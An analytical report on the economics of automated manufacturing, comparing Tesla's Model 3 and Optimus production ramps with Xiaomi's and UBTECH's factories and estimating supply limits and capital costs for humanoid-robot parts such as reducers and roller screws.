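Longer hours reduce the capital needed for a given output:

capital per yearly unit = plant cost ÷ (units per hour × hours run per year)

A hypothetical plant costs 100 million dollars and makes 50 units an hour. On a single shift of 2,000 hours a year, it makes 100,000 units, which works out to 1,000 dollars of capital per unit of annual output. If automation raises the plant's cost to 160 million dollars but lets it run for 6,000 hours a year, it makes 300,000 units, and the capital per unit of annual output falls to 533 dollars. Automation lowers this figure as long as it raises the plant's cost by a smaller factor than it raises the hours.

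Xiaomi's first car plant shows how longer operating hours can raise output. Caixin Global (2021) reported a plan for two phases, each with a capacity of 150,000 cars a year, but gave no investment figure. KrASIA's *China's Xiaomi takes on Tesla, armed with 1,000 EV factory robots* later reported that the first factory was making around 1,000 cars a day, one every 76 seconds. Over 300 working days that is 300,000 cars, twice the planned annual capacity of one phase. Making 1,000 cars a day at that pace takes about 21 hours, so the original capacity figure was probably based on a single shift.

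Xiaomi got those hours by hiring a second shift, with 1,000 people on each. Any factory that can find the staff can do the same, and large car plants commonly do. Full automation would raise their hours less, perhaps from 6,000 to 8,000 a year, which would cut capital per unit of yearly output by a quarter if the plant cost no more. The listed capacities of Tesla's plants already assume long hours, so dividing the plants' cost by three because robots can work around the clock would overstate the saving.

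### Tesla's Model 3 line

Tesla tried to automate further with the Model 3, its first mass-market car, and the attempt delayed the car by about six months. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had promised a factory so automated that it would itself look like a machine. Production began in July 2017. The company planned to reach 5,000 cars a week by the end of that year and 10,000 a week sometime in 2018.

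| Target set or repeated | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 5,000 a week by the end of 2017 | 793 in the last seven working days of the year |
| November 2017 | 5,000 a week by the end of March 2018 | 2,020 in the week to early April |
| January 2018 | 2,500 a week by the end of March 2018 | 2,020 in the week to early April |
| January 2018 | 5,000 a week by the end of June 2018 | 5,031 in the last week of June |

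At the end of 2017, Tesla had paid for much of the equipment to make 5,000 cars a week but was making fewer than 800, so it had spent several times as much capital per car of weekly output as it had planned. It did not reach 10,000 a week in 2018.

The first bottleneck was in Nevada, where automated machines packed battery cells into modules. Tesla blamed the complexity of the module and the process, and Musk told investors that a subcontractor had done such poor work on part of the line that Tesla had to rewrite the software. In the meantime, workers assembled modules by hand. At the car plant in Fremont, Tesla had installed an elaborate network of conveyors to carry parts to the line, but it did not work and Tesla removed it.

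One robot was meant to place a fibreglass mat on top of the battery pack. It often failed to pick up the soft material or positioned it incorrectly. Engineers then found that the mat made no noticeable difference to noise in the car and removed it from the design. In April 2018 Musk wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that humans were underrated.

Tesla met its June target partly by building another assembly line in a large tent beside the factory. That line used more people and simpler equipment, and it produced about a fifth of the Model 3s in the record week. Tesla still kept the robots in the body shop, and in 2018 it brought in new automated battery-module machines from Grohmann, its German engineering subsidiary.

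### Would better AI have prevented the delay?

More capable AI would have helped with some of Tesla's problems more than others. A camera and a better control model might have let the robot handle the fibreglass mat, and AI could have rewritten the module line's software faster than Tesla's engineers did. The problem with the conveyors was the layout of the machinery. An AI that designed the whole line might have avoided it, but someone would still have had to build the line and find out where it jammed.

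An automated line can also be unreliable even when each of its machines is reliable. If a line has *n* stations in a row with no stock between them, and each works a fraction *a* of the time, independently of the others, the whole line works about *a*ⁿ of the time. A line of 50 stations works about 61 per cent of the time if each station works 99 per cent of the time, and about 95 per cent if each works 99.9 per cent. AI that detects faults early or recovers from them without waiting for a technician could therefore raise output a great deal, even if it could not do assembly tasks such as fitting a cable.

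There is some recent evidence that AI does this sort of work. Huy Duc reports that Xiaomi's control system adjusts the pressure of its glue pumps when the weather changes the thickness of the glue. According to Schmidt, Xiaomi can convert a line to a new phone in ten hours, down from a week. Both claims come from Xiaomi itself, and successive phones are similar, so we can infer little from a ten-hour conversion about starting up a new line for a new product.

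The cost of integration also seems to be falling. The Star describes an 11-worker workshop in Guangzhou whose owner was about to pay $40,000 for a robot arm that watches a person weld an oven and then copies the job. Four years earlier, a comparable system cost nearly $140,000 and was available only from foreign suppliers. Some of the drop reflects Chinese competition, but an arm that learns by watching also needs less programming. The International Federation of Robotics reports that easier programming and integration are reducing the cost of deploying robots.

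Deloitte predicts that growth in industrial robots will stay modest unless companies solve problems with data quality, integration and security. Many companies lack clean data to train the robots on, and their older machines don't connect easily to new ones. Robot sales passed 600,000 in 2025, so Deloitte's premise that yearly sales were stuck at about 500,000 is out of date. The integration problems could still be real, because many of the new robots may be doing the same welding and handling jobs as the old ones.

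The jobs that people kept are stronger evidence for doubt. Zeekr had hundreds of robots, planned to buy many more, and used AI inspection, but its workers were still fitting wiring harnesses by hand in 2025. Humanoid robot makers have the same difficulty automating assembly. At a new plant in Beijing, ten workers assemble each robot in about 40 minutes, according to People's Daily Online's *北京・天津・河北初の年間1万台規模エンボディドAIロボット・スーパー工場を訪ねる* (2026).

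Xiaomi's car plant is the most useful comparison with Tesla's Model 3 production. Xiaomi had never made a car before, and the plant opened with more than 700 robots. It moved to two full shifts in June 2024, a few months after production began, and All About Industries reports that it had built 500,000 cars by November 2025. A heavily automated new plant can evidently start up quickly. But each shift also had 1,000 people, so the plant's success doesn't show that AI can now do the jobs Tesla's robots couldn't do.

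## Humanoid robot factories: targets, spending and output

Humanoid robot makers have announced plants designed to build from 10,000 to 10 million robots a year. In mid-2026 the fastest makers were building several hundred a week. Most makers have disclosed little about what their factories cost.

The table lists target, capacity, output and spending separately. "Undisclosed" means the company has not published the figure, and "unclear" means the figure cannot be determined from public information.

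| Maker and plant | Target, robots a year | Installed capacity | Present output | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Fremont | 1 million | undisclosed | several hundred a week in August 2026, by a press report | undisclosed |
| Tesla, Texas | 10 million | none yet, under construction | none | undisclosed |
| UBTECH, Liuzhou | over 10,000 | 10,000, by the company's account | unclear | unclear |
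| Agibot, China | unclear | unclear | 15,000 built by June 2026 | unclear |
| Unitree, China | unclear | unclear | about 11,000 built by March 2026 | unclear |
| Figure, California | 12,000 from the first line | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| Agility, Oregon | 10,000 | unclear | 150 to 500 a year, by an outside estimate | unclear |
| Hyundai and Boston Dynamics, United States | 30,000 by 2028 | unclear | unclear | unclear |

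Figure, a Californian start-up, announced its plant in March 2025. Hyundai, which controls the robot maker Boston Dynamics, announced its American robot factory that August as part of a 26-billion-dollar investment plan. The plan also covers cars and steel, so the total doesn't show how much the robot factory will cost. Agility's plant has been open the longest, but its output is still far below its target. The three companies' targets total 52,000 robots a year. Tesla would match that at Fremont alone if it made 1,000 robots a week, its reported aim for the end of 2026.

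### Tesla's first robots at Fremont

Tesla stopped making the Model S and Model X in early May 2026 and began installing robot lines in their place. *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up* (Schurman, 2026) put the conversion at 46 days. The full conversion must have taken longer, because Tesla was still installing the lines when it published its second-quarter update, and in October Elon Musk said that most of the equipment was in place. The 46 days may cover clearing out the car lines and fitting the first robot stations.

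On 21 October Tesla announced that production had begun on the high-volume line and that the first production-quality robots had come off it. The Fremont line's status changed from "Construction" to "Early Ramp". The capacity entry stayed blank, according to Yi Yuqin's *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (2026), and Tesla gave no figures for output, orders or robot revenue. It also set no production target in the update, as EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) noted.

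The only output figures come from the press. In late September, *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* in The Information reported that production had risen roughly tenfold in recent months. According to a summary of that report in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla made a few dozen robots a week during small-batch testing in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted a continuous automated line making more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year, and eventually about 20,000 a week.

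If "several hundred" means 300 to 500 a week, Tesla was building robots at a rate of 16,000 to 26,000 a year in August, around 2 per cent of what it plans for Fremont. That rate is more than twice the International Federation of Robotics' count of humanoids sold worldwide in 2025.

On the October earnings call, Musk said that reaching 20,000 robots a week would take at least a year. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the design is still changing. The hand is the main hardware problem, and Tesla also has to make sure a robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. Each robot has about 10,000 parts, and a shortage of any one of them can hold up the line. In early December, Musk said Tesla could reach large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production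 Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026).

Going from 1,000 robots a week at the end of 2026 to 20,000 a week at the end of 2027 would mean doubling output about every 12 weeks for a year. Tesla managed a slightly faster pace for the first half of 2018, when weekly Model 3 output doubled about every ten weeks. But the Model 3 had a settled design, and Tesla already made cars.

Making 20,000 robots a week means finishing one every 30 seconds, day and night. Xiaomi's car plant makes a car every 76 seconds. Tesla could reach 20,000 a week by running several slower lines side by side, but each extra line would need its own machines and floor space.

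### Where Tesla's robots go

Tesla keeps nearly all of its robots. Lambert reports that most are for testing, training and data collection, and those at work in Tesla's factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. The version Tesla intends to sell has to meet stricter durability standards than the one it is building now. Musk expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027, starting with jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock.

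Tesla collects driving data from its customers' cars but has no comparable fleet of robots, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. Building them would take 10 to 20 weeks at 1,000 a week, so Tesla can keep an early line busy without customers. At 20,000 a week, it would take a week or less, and Tesla would then need outside buyers, or a great deal of work in its own factories, to justify that rate.

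The Texas plant is further off. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (Hu, 2026) describes it as a second line, still in preparation, with a long-term design capacity of 10 million robots a year. It will make the next version of the robot, Optimus 4, according to *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript and summary of Tesla's July earnings call. Tesla plans to make more of the parts there itself, including some circuit boards. That would raise the plant's capital cost per robot and lower what Tesla pays suppliers for the use of their plants.

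### What Tesla is spending

Tesla began 2026 with a capital expenditure forecast of about $20 billion for the year and raised it to more than $25 billion in April, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B*. In October, Tesla lowered the forecast to "in excess of $20 billion" in its quarterly filing. These totals cover the whole company, including the Optimus lines, AI computing, Cybercab production and a chip factory that Tesla is building with SpaceX, according to Ifeng's *特斯拉Q3财报* (2026).

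There is little evidence that the cut means Tesla is slowing down its robot plans. Tesla did not say what it would spend less on, according to *Tesla cuts spending before potential SpaceX deal* (Reuters, in BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, attributed the saving to efficient use of capital. Some of the difference may be due to the timing of payments. At the end of September, Tesla had booked but not yet paid for 3.67 billion dollars of equipment and construction, up from 1.63 billion a year earlier.

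Tesla does not publish how much it spends on Optimus, but its total spending sets a very loose upper limit. It paid out 13.01 billion dollars in the first nine months of 2026, and unpaid bills bring the total to 16.7 billion. If all of that had gone into the Fremont robot line, the cost would be 16,700 dollars for each robot of planned yearly capacity. The real figure must be far lower, since the filing lists computing infrastructure and data centres among the main reasons for the year's spending.

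Tesla's car plants allow a better guess at the cost. Based on the company's averages, new tooling for lines with a capacity of 100,000 cars would cost about $210 million, and new tooling and machinery together would cost about $1.1 billion.

| Yearly capacity the Fremont line reaches | Capital per yearly robot, tooling only | Tooling and machinery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $210 | $1,100 |
| 300,000 | $700 | $3,700 |
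| 100,000 | $2,100 | $11,000 |

The guess assumes that equipping factory space to build robots costs about as much as equipping it to build cars. It could be too high, because a robot line needs no body presses or paint ovens, or too low, if Tesla needs many more machines in the same space to reach its target.

The Texas target of 10 million robots a year would strain even Tesla's budget. Converting car plant costs by mass, which gives the lower estimate of the two methods described earlier, put the factories at 14 billion dollars or more. That is about 70 per cent of Tesla's forecast capital expenditure for 2026, which also has to cover several other large projects. Converting by floor area gave at least 140 billion dollars. Tesla could build the plant in stages over many years, but at its current rate of spending it would not finish soon.

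### Cars out, robots in

Fremont is an unusually direct test of how many robots a car plant could make, because Tesla is replacing its Model S and Model X lines there with robot production. Tesla listed the installed capacity of those lines as 100,000 cars a year, but they were making far fewer. In 2025 Tesla built 53,900 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y. This is an upper limit for the Model S and Model X, because it includes Cybertrucks, which are built in Texas.

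The true number may be about half that. Tesla made 7,004 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y in the third quarter of 2026, after production of the Model S and Model X had ended. That is a rate of about 28,000 a year. If Tesla's other lines made the same number in 2025, subtracting it leaves about 26,000 Model S and Model X cars. This estimate is rough, because the 2026 figure includes the new Cybercab and Cybertruck output may have changed.

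| Optimus robots a year | Per car of old capacity | Per car built in 2025, at the upper limit of 53,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 to 26,000 (the August rate) | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 52,000 (the aim for the end of 2026) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 million (the target) | 10 | 19 |

If Tesla reaches 1,000 robots a week, the site will be making about as many robots as it made cars, or perhaps twice as many if the lower estimate for the old models is right. That would be a fast start for a new product. Reaching the planned ratio of ten robots per car of capacity would confirm Todd's estimate by mass, but the site currently makes fewer robots than even Denain and Rivière's estimate by floor area implies.

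It is fairer to compare the robot lines' capacity with the car lines' capacity than with the number of cars actually built. The Model S and Model X were old, expensive models, and weak demand probably limited their output more than the equipment did. Ten robots per car would overstate what other car plants could do if the robot lines take up more floor space than the old car lines did, or if Tesla makes many of the robot's parts in other buildings.

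Staffing is another difference. Tesla moved workers and engineers from the old lines to work on the robots, along with dozens more from the Model Y. Engineers are often scarcer than machines while production is ramping up, and a company that converted many plants at once could not staff each of them this way.

### UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou

The Chinese company UBTECH started production at its new factory in the southern city of Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. The plant covers 14,000 square metres, finishes a robot every ten minutes and has a planned capacity of more than 10,000 a year, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026).

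At six robots an hour, making 10,000 takes about 1,670 hours, or 208 working days with one eight-hour shift a day. UBTECH's capacity figure therefore seems to assume one shift, and the same equipment could make several times as many robots if the company found the staff, parts and buyers.

| Operating hours a year | Robots a year | Robots per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| 1,670 (implied by the company's figures) | 10,000 | 0.7 |
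| 4,000 (two shifts) | 24,000 | 1.7 |
| 6,000 (three shifts) | 36,000 | 2.6 |
| 8,760 (without stopping) | 52,600 | 3.8 |

Car factories make about 1.1 vehicles per square metre a year, so on the same floor area Liuzhou would make about two-thirds of a robot for each car on one shift and 2.4 on three. The three-shift figure is the fairer comparison because large car plants commonly run long hours. It falls between Todd's ratio of 9.4 and Denain and Rivière's 0.9, but is closer to 0.9. The main weakness is that UBTECH's pace is a company claim about a plant that had only just opened. Liuzhou also appears to be mainly an assembly plant, whereas many car plants press and paint their own bodies.

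Running UBTECH's factory for 6,000 hours a year instead of 1,670 would cut the capital cost per unit of annual output by 72 per cent, whatever the company paid for it. A buyer in a hurry would extend the factory's hours before building a second plant.

UBTECH's Liuzhou plant would make about 1,000 robots a week if it ran without a break, which is Tesla's reported aim for the end of 2026. Making 20,000 a week would take twenty such plants, with a combined floor area of 280,000 square metres, roughly the size of Ford's car plant in Louisville. To reach that rate, Tesla would have to make far more robots per square metre than UBTECH does, or use a large part of its Fremont factory.

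UBTECH can produce a robot every ten minutes even if each takes longer to build, because it assembles several at once. At its rotating workbenches, people, robot arms and lifting aids put together different models side by side. At the new plant in Beijing described earlier, ten workers take about 40 minutes to assemble a robot. Four such teams, starting ten minutes apart, would match UBTECH's pace.

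Testing takes much longer than that. Every finished robot goes through more than four hours of tests, according to *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (Cao, 2026). At six robots an hour, at least 24 must be in testing at any time. A plant making one every 30 seconds with the same tests would need room to test about 480 at once. Shorter tests would save space but let more faulty robots through, and durability is one of the problems Musk says Tesla still has to solve.

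UBTECH advertises the plant as "robots making robots". Its humanoids work alongside people, stacking and unstacking goods, loading machines and carrying materials. Driverless carts and forklifts handle much of the transport between stations. These jobs are useful but among the easier ones to automate, and the company has not claimed that humanoids do the final assembly.

The single shift makes sense given UBTECH's sales of 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, up from 45 a year earlier. At one every ten minutes, the Liuzhou factory could have built all 921 in 154 hours, or about four working weeks. Orders would have to grow more than fivefold from the first-half rate to fill one shift.

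### China's output and who buys the robots

*China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (Zhang Jiaqi, 2026) reports that Wei Wei, an official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, said in October that China's total humanoid robot production had passed 40,000 by the end of June and should exceed 100,000 in 2026. As worded, the 40,000 could include robots made in earlier years, but Gasgoo's *116,000 New Enterprises Added in First Half* (2026) attributes about 20,000 robots to 2025 and more than 40,000 to the first half of 2026 alone.

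Gasgoo's version fits the other evidence better. If the 40,000 included the 20,000 from 2025, China would have made at most about 20,000 in the first half of 2026 and would need to make 80,000 in the second. UBTECH alone sold 16,123 humanoids of all sizes in the first half. If the ministry counts UBTECH's smaller machines, that would leave only about 4,000 for every other Chinese maker. On Gasgoo's version, the industry needs to make about 60,000 in the second half, or 2,300 a week, 50% more than in the first.

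Agibot, a Shanghai company, announced its 5,000th robot in December 2025 and its 15,000th in early June 2026, so it seems to have built about 10,000 in six months, or nearly 400 a week. That is close to Tesla's reported rate in August, though Agibot's range includes small and wheeled models. Unitree, based in Hangzhou, had built about 11,000 robots by March 2026. That is probably a running total, like Agibot's, since the company reported shipping just over 5,500 humanoids in all of 2025.

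The national total mixes very different machines. Only 6 per cent of the humanoids that UBTECH sold in the first half were full-size, though they brought in 46 per cent of the company's revenue. If other makers sell a similar mix, most of China's 100,000 humanoids will be too small to take over a factory worker's station. The figure for 2025 is also in some doubt, because the ministry's 20,000 for China alone is higher than Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world and nearly three times the International Federation of Robotics' narrower count. These totals probably overstate the robot workforce by a good deal.

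Even if the figure of 100,000 robots a year is accurate, it is a tenth of what Tesla plans for Fremont and a hundredth of its target for Texas.

Factories are not yet the main customers for humanoid robots. Several of UBTECH's largest orders in 2025 were for data-collection centres, where people guide robots through tasks to produce examples for AI models. The Chinese government is trying to widen the market. Companies are testing robots in more than 300 priority settings, including warehouses, restaurants, shops and homes, and it wants more businesses to open their premises for trials.

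Some of this demand could disappear quickly, because laboratories and data centres stop buying once they have enough robots. A factory that saves money with each robot will keep ordering until it runs out of suitable jobs for them. For now, investors are paying for much of the expansion. Chinese companies working on robots and other AI systems with bodies raised 93.5 billion yuan (about 13 billion dollars) in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, so they can afford to build capacity well before industrial customers need it.

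## The factories that make robot parts

Parts plants would probably cost more than the factories that assemble the robots. By a rough estimate, suppliers would need 6,000 to 11,000 dollars of capital for each robot of yearly capacity, compared with a few thousand for assembly. Much of that estimate depends on assumptions, because few suppliers publish both a plant's cost and its capacity.

A small team can assemble a humanoid in under an hour, almost certainly because the joints arrive finished. Other factories have already cut the gears, ground the screws, wound the motors and calibrated the sensors.

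### What is inside a humanoid

| Part | What it does | Rough number in one robot |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | move the joints | 20 to 30 or more in the body, and up to 50 for dexterous hands |
| Reducers | turn a motor's speed into force | about 22 in a simple design |
| Roller screws | turn rotation into a straight push or pull | none to 14, depending on the design |
| Bearings | let parts turn with little friction | dozens, often over 100 |
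| Magnets | make the motors turn | a few kilograms |
| Encoders | measure the angle of a joint | one or two per actuator |
| Torque and force sensors | measure how hard a joint or hand is pushing | a few to one per joint |
| Cameras | let the robot see | fewer than seven |
| Battery | powers the robot | one, of about 2 kilowatt-hours |
| Computer | runs the AI model | one, plus small controllers for the motors |

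The reducer count comes from Denain and Rivière, whose design has 6 planetary and 4 cycloidal reducers. Their supply figures imply another 12 strain wave reducers.

A small electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. Suppose one turns 3,000 times a minute with a torque of 1 newton-metre. A reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 slows it to 30 turns a minute and, after friction losses, raises the torque to nearly 100 newton-metres, enough to lift a heavy limb.

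In a planetary reducer, several gears circle a central one. This type suits joints that carry a lot of weight, such as the thighs. In a cycloidal reducer, common in elbows, a disc with a wavy edge rolls around inside a ring of pins. A strain wave reducer is the most compact. It has a thin steel cup with teeth on the outside, which an oval core presses against a stiff toothed ring. The ring has slightly more teeth than the cup, so each turn of the core moves the cup by only the difference:

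reduction ratio = teeth on the cup ÷ (teeth on the ring − teeth on the cup)

With 200 teeth on the cup and 202 on the ring, the gear ratio is 100 to 1. The cup has to bend twice in every turn of the motor without cracking, so both the steel and the shape of the teeth have to be very good.

Some joints push and pull like a muscle instead of turning. Their motors drive a planetary roller screw, a threaded shaft surrounded by threaded rollers inside a nut. The rollers spread the load over many points of contact, so the screw can survive the shock of a footstep. Cheaper ball screws and lead screws do the same job under lighter loads.

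Most robot motors use magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. Making 10 million robots a year, with 3 kilograms of magnets in each, would use 30,000 tonnes of magnets a year, perhaps a tenth of what the world makes. China makes most of these magnets, so for other countries export controls are a bigger risk than a lack of factories. In April 2025 Musk said Chinese controls on magnets had affected Optimus production.

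### How many robots existing parts supply could support

The ceiling for each part is a simple division:

robots per year = yearly world output of the part ÷ number in each robot

The part with the lowest result sets the limit for the whole robot. Denain and Rivière made this comparison for the main components of a humanoid.

| Part | Humanoids a year if robots took all existing supply |
|---|---|
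| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 |
| Lead screws | 2,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Reducers are the tightest constraint. The world makes about 17 million precision reducers a year: 3 million planetary, 2 million cycloidal and 12 million strain wave. The estimated supply limits for sensors, screws and motors are probably too low, because public data on who makes these parts is scarce.

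Other parts are plentiful. Factories make 7 billion cameras a year and batteries with a total capacity of 2 billion kilowatt-hours. Ten million humanoids with 2-kilowatt-hour packs would need 1 per cent of that capacity. Factories also make tens of billions of bearings a year, but most are ordinary ball bearings, and a strain wave reducer needs a thin one that flexes.

The table assumes that all existing supply goes to humanoids, leaving none for other customers, the most important of which are makers of industrial robots. A large robot arm typically has cycloidal reducers in its three or four heaviest joints. If half of the 600,000 industrial robots that factories installed in 2025 had three of these reducers each, they used 900,000, or 45 per cent of world output. The remaining 1.1 million would be enough for 275,000 humanoids. A buyer building automated factories would want robot arms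 too, so using all the reducers in humanoids would slow another part of the same project.

On the other hand, the ceilings are based on suppliers' current output, not on what their machines could make. A reducer plant that runs one shift could raise its output without buying more machines, as UBTECH's assembly plant could.

Humanoid production is still some way below the limit set by the supply of cycloidal reducers. If each of the 100,000 humanoids that China expects to make in 2026 had four of these reducers, they would use a fifth of world output. Many of those robots are small and probably use fewer.

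### The ceiling for robots with dexterous hands

Denain and Rivière's robot is a low-to-medium-end design without very dexterous hands. They put Tesla's current Optimus at roughly 50 actuators per hand, and say that a shift to such designs could multiply the reducers per robot by three or more. Basenor's *Tesla Optimus Gen 3 Hands*, a blog post by a seller of Tesla accessories, gives 25 actuators per arm, or 50 for the pair.

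The lower count is more likely to be right. It fits a hand with 22 independent movements and three more in the wrist and forearm. It also fits the tripling, because adding 50 reducers to 22 gives 72, or 3.3 times as many, while adding 100 would give 5.5 times as many.

If every extra actuator needed one strain wave reducer, the ceiling would fall sharply.

| Design | Strain wave reducers per robot | Humanoids a year |
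|---|---|---|
| Simple hands | 12 | 1,000,000 |
| 50 more for both hands | 62 | 194,000 |
| 100 more for both hands | 112 | 107,000 |

These ceilings are a better measure of demand than a forecast of output. Finger reducers are much smaller than those in a knee or shoulder, so Denain and Rivière doubt that existing makers could supply them with their current capacity. Some hands also use tiny planetary gears or screws. Building a million robots a year, each with 50 hand actuators, would take up to 50 million miniature drives of some type, about three times the world's present output of all three kinds of precision reducer.

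Many robots could do without such hands. Denain and Rivière point out that warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require full dexterity, and that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. If only one robot in five had the 50 extra actuators, robots would average 22 strain wave reducers each, and the ceiling would be about 545,000, almost the same as the limit the other reducers impose. But a robot workforce that replaced all human workers would also have to fit wiring harnesses and thread cables, so at least some of the robots would need dexterous hands.

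### The capital cost of parts plants

The best cost figures are for roller screws. Beite Technology, a Chinese maker of car chassis parts, is building two plants to make them, and a November 2025 broker's note on the company gives each plant's planned investment and capacity. Dollar figures below use 7 yuan to the dollar.

| Plant | Investment | Screws a year | Capital per yearly screw |
|---|---|---|---|
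| Kunshan, China | 1.85 billion yuan ($264 million) | 2.6 million | $102 |
| Thailand | about 350 million yuan ($50 million) | 800,000 | $63 |

The Kunshan plant also houses research, testing and sales, which may be why it costs more per screw. If both plants reached only 60 per cent of their planned capacity, the cost would rise to between 104 and 169 dollars per screw of yearly output.

Reducer makers' filings are less helpful. Leaderdrive, a leading Chinese maker of strain wave reducers, raised 1.40 billion yuan after fees from a share sale in 2024. In a January 2025 notice, the company said it could keep up to 1.3 billion yuan of this in deposits and other safe products for up to a year, so the amount raised is no guide to the capital cost of a reducer plant.

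Reducers and roller screws are both small, hardened steel parts with precise teeth or threads, so a similar capital cost is a reasonable guess. If so, a robot with 28 body joints, each with one screw or reducer, would need the following supplier capital.

| Parts | Capital per yearly part | Capital per yearly robot | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 screws or reducers for the body | $60 to $100 | $1,700 to $2,800 | Beite's two plants |
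| 50 miniature drives for the hands | $30 to $50 | $1,500 to $2,500 | assumes half the cost of a body part |
| Motors, magnets, sensors, bearings, battery and electronics | not separated | $3,200 to $5,300 | assumes as much again as the two rows above |
| Total | | $6,400 to $10,600 | |

Only the top row is based on plant data, and its figure for reducers is a guess. The total excludes the factory that makes the robot's AI chips.

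Tesla's accounts allow a rough check on the total in the table. The company has about 17,900 dollars of buildings and equipment per car of yearly capacity, and its cars sell for around 40,000 dollars, so at full capacity it needs about 45 cents of capital for each dollar of yearly sales. If parts makers have a similar ratio, the total would match a robot with 14,000 to 24,000 dollars of parts. Counterpoint Research's *Tesla to Leverage EV Experience and Chinese Partners to Ace Humanoids Market* puts the current cost of making an Optimus above 60,000 dollars. Parts worth that much would need 27,000 dollars of capital at the same ratio. But early costs include a lot of hand labour, scrap and small orders, so they are a poor guide to how much machinery a mature supplier needs.

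Based on the range in the table, the parts factories for 10 million robots a year would cost 64 to 106 billion dollars. The assembly plants would cost 30 billion, at 3,000 dollars per robot of annual capacity. They would cost more than the parts factories only if robots took up nearly as much factory space as cars, as Denain and Rivière's floor-area conversion implies they would.

The two sums can overlap. Tesla makes many Optimus parts itself, so some of the machines at its Fremont site belong in the parts total. Adding the cost of a full set of supplier plants to Tesla's whole robot budget would count those machines twice.

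### The machines that make the parts

To make the shaft of a roller screw, the manufacturer cuts a rough thread into a steel bar and heats the steel to harden it, which distorts it slightly. A grinding machine then removes the last fraction of a millimetre, to a tolerance of a few micrometres. The nut and the rollers need similar treatment. Manufacturers can make gear teeth the same way, although the thin cup of a strain wave reducer needs a gentler process.

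Switzerland's Reishauer and Germany's Kapp Niles make gear grinders, Drake in the United States makes thread grinders, and Qinchuan is a large Chinese producer. Precision grinders commonly cost from a few hundred thousand dollars to more than a million, and delivery can take many months because the makers build most machines to order.

Beite's budget limits how long it can grind each screw. Suppose $60 of the $100 of capital per screw of annual capacity goes to equipment, about the same share as at Tesla, and all of that $60 buys grinders.

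| Price of one grinder | Screws it must finish each year | Time per screw at 6,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 16,700 | 22 minutes |
| $300,000 | 5,000 | 72 minutes |

The machine has to grind the shaft, the nut and all the rollers in that time. It actually has less time than that, because the budget also has to cover lathes, furnaces and inspection equipment. A plant this cheap must therefore rely mainly on low-cost machines or on faster methods such as whirling, in which a ring of hard cutting tools spins around the shaft and leaves little to grind.

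Ten million robots a year, with 14 roller screws each, would need 140 million screws, and the equipment to make them would cost 8.4 billion dollars. That is about a tenth of the very roughly 80 billion dollars of machines that the world's machine tool makers sell each year. Supplying it could be hard because precision grinders are a small part of that market, and reducers and bearings would need them too. The screws alone would take 28,000 grinders at 300,000 dollars each.

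Grinders also contain ball screws and precision bearings, so grinder makers would compete with robot companies for some of the same parts. A buyer in a hurry might have to pay for more grinder production first, then for the screw plants, and then for the robots. Money spent on grinder production would produce no extra robots for a year or more.

### Does Optimus have a supply chain?

Musk told investors on Tesla's July 2026 earnings call that "With Optimus, there is no supply chain." He said electric cars could use existing suppliers of wheels, mirrors and windscreens, but every part of the robot was new, so Tesla had to build up suppliers from nothing or make the parts itself. He therefore expected the early part of the ramp to be long and flat. Counterpoint Research, by contrast, says Tesla has a well-established supply chain and its main suppliers are adding capacity in China and abroad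 to support 20,000 robots a week.

The supply chain that Counterpoint describes may be the one Tesla has been building, which would resolve much of the contradiction. Screws, motors and reducers existed before Optimus, but a supplier that makes reducers for factory arms still has to design and test a different reducer for Optimus and tool up to produce it. Musk also has a reason to stress the difficulty, since doing so lowers expectations for early output.

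There is good evidence that Chinese suppliers can build plants quickly. Beite started building at Kunshan in March 2025, had finished the main structure by late November and expected to complete the site in December. That is about nine months, compared with the two years planned for the Thai plant, and Denain and Rivière think it is close to the fastest possible for a factory in China. They also note that making reducers does not require clean rooms, and that Chinese parts makers work close to their customers and accept lower margins than the established Japanese firms.

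A parts factory can have quality problems even after it is built. Lambert reports that some Optimus suppliers could not maintain quality as volumes rose, and that misaligned parts caused problems on the assembly line. Tesla was making only several hundred robots a week at the time. This supports Musk's view more than Counterpoint's, at least for parts made to a new design.

Suppliers also take a large risk when they build early. Beite's investment in Kunshan is bigger than its revenue for the first nine months of 2025 (1.71 billion yuan) and about 23 times its profit for that period. If humanoid sales disappoint, its customers in the car industry have little use for millions of roller screws. Stock market investors are taking on some of this risk at other firms. Zhejiang Fine Motion, which makes reducers for robot joints, said in its draft prospectus of March 2026 that one reason for listing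 its shares was to overcome a capacity bottleneck.

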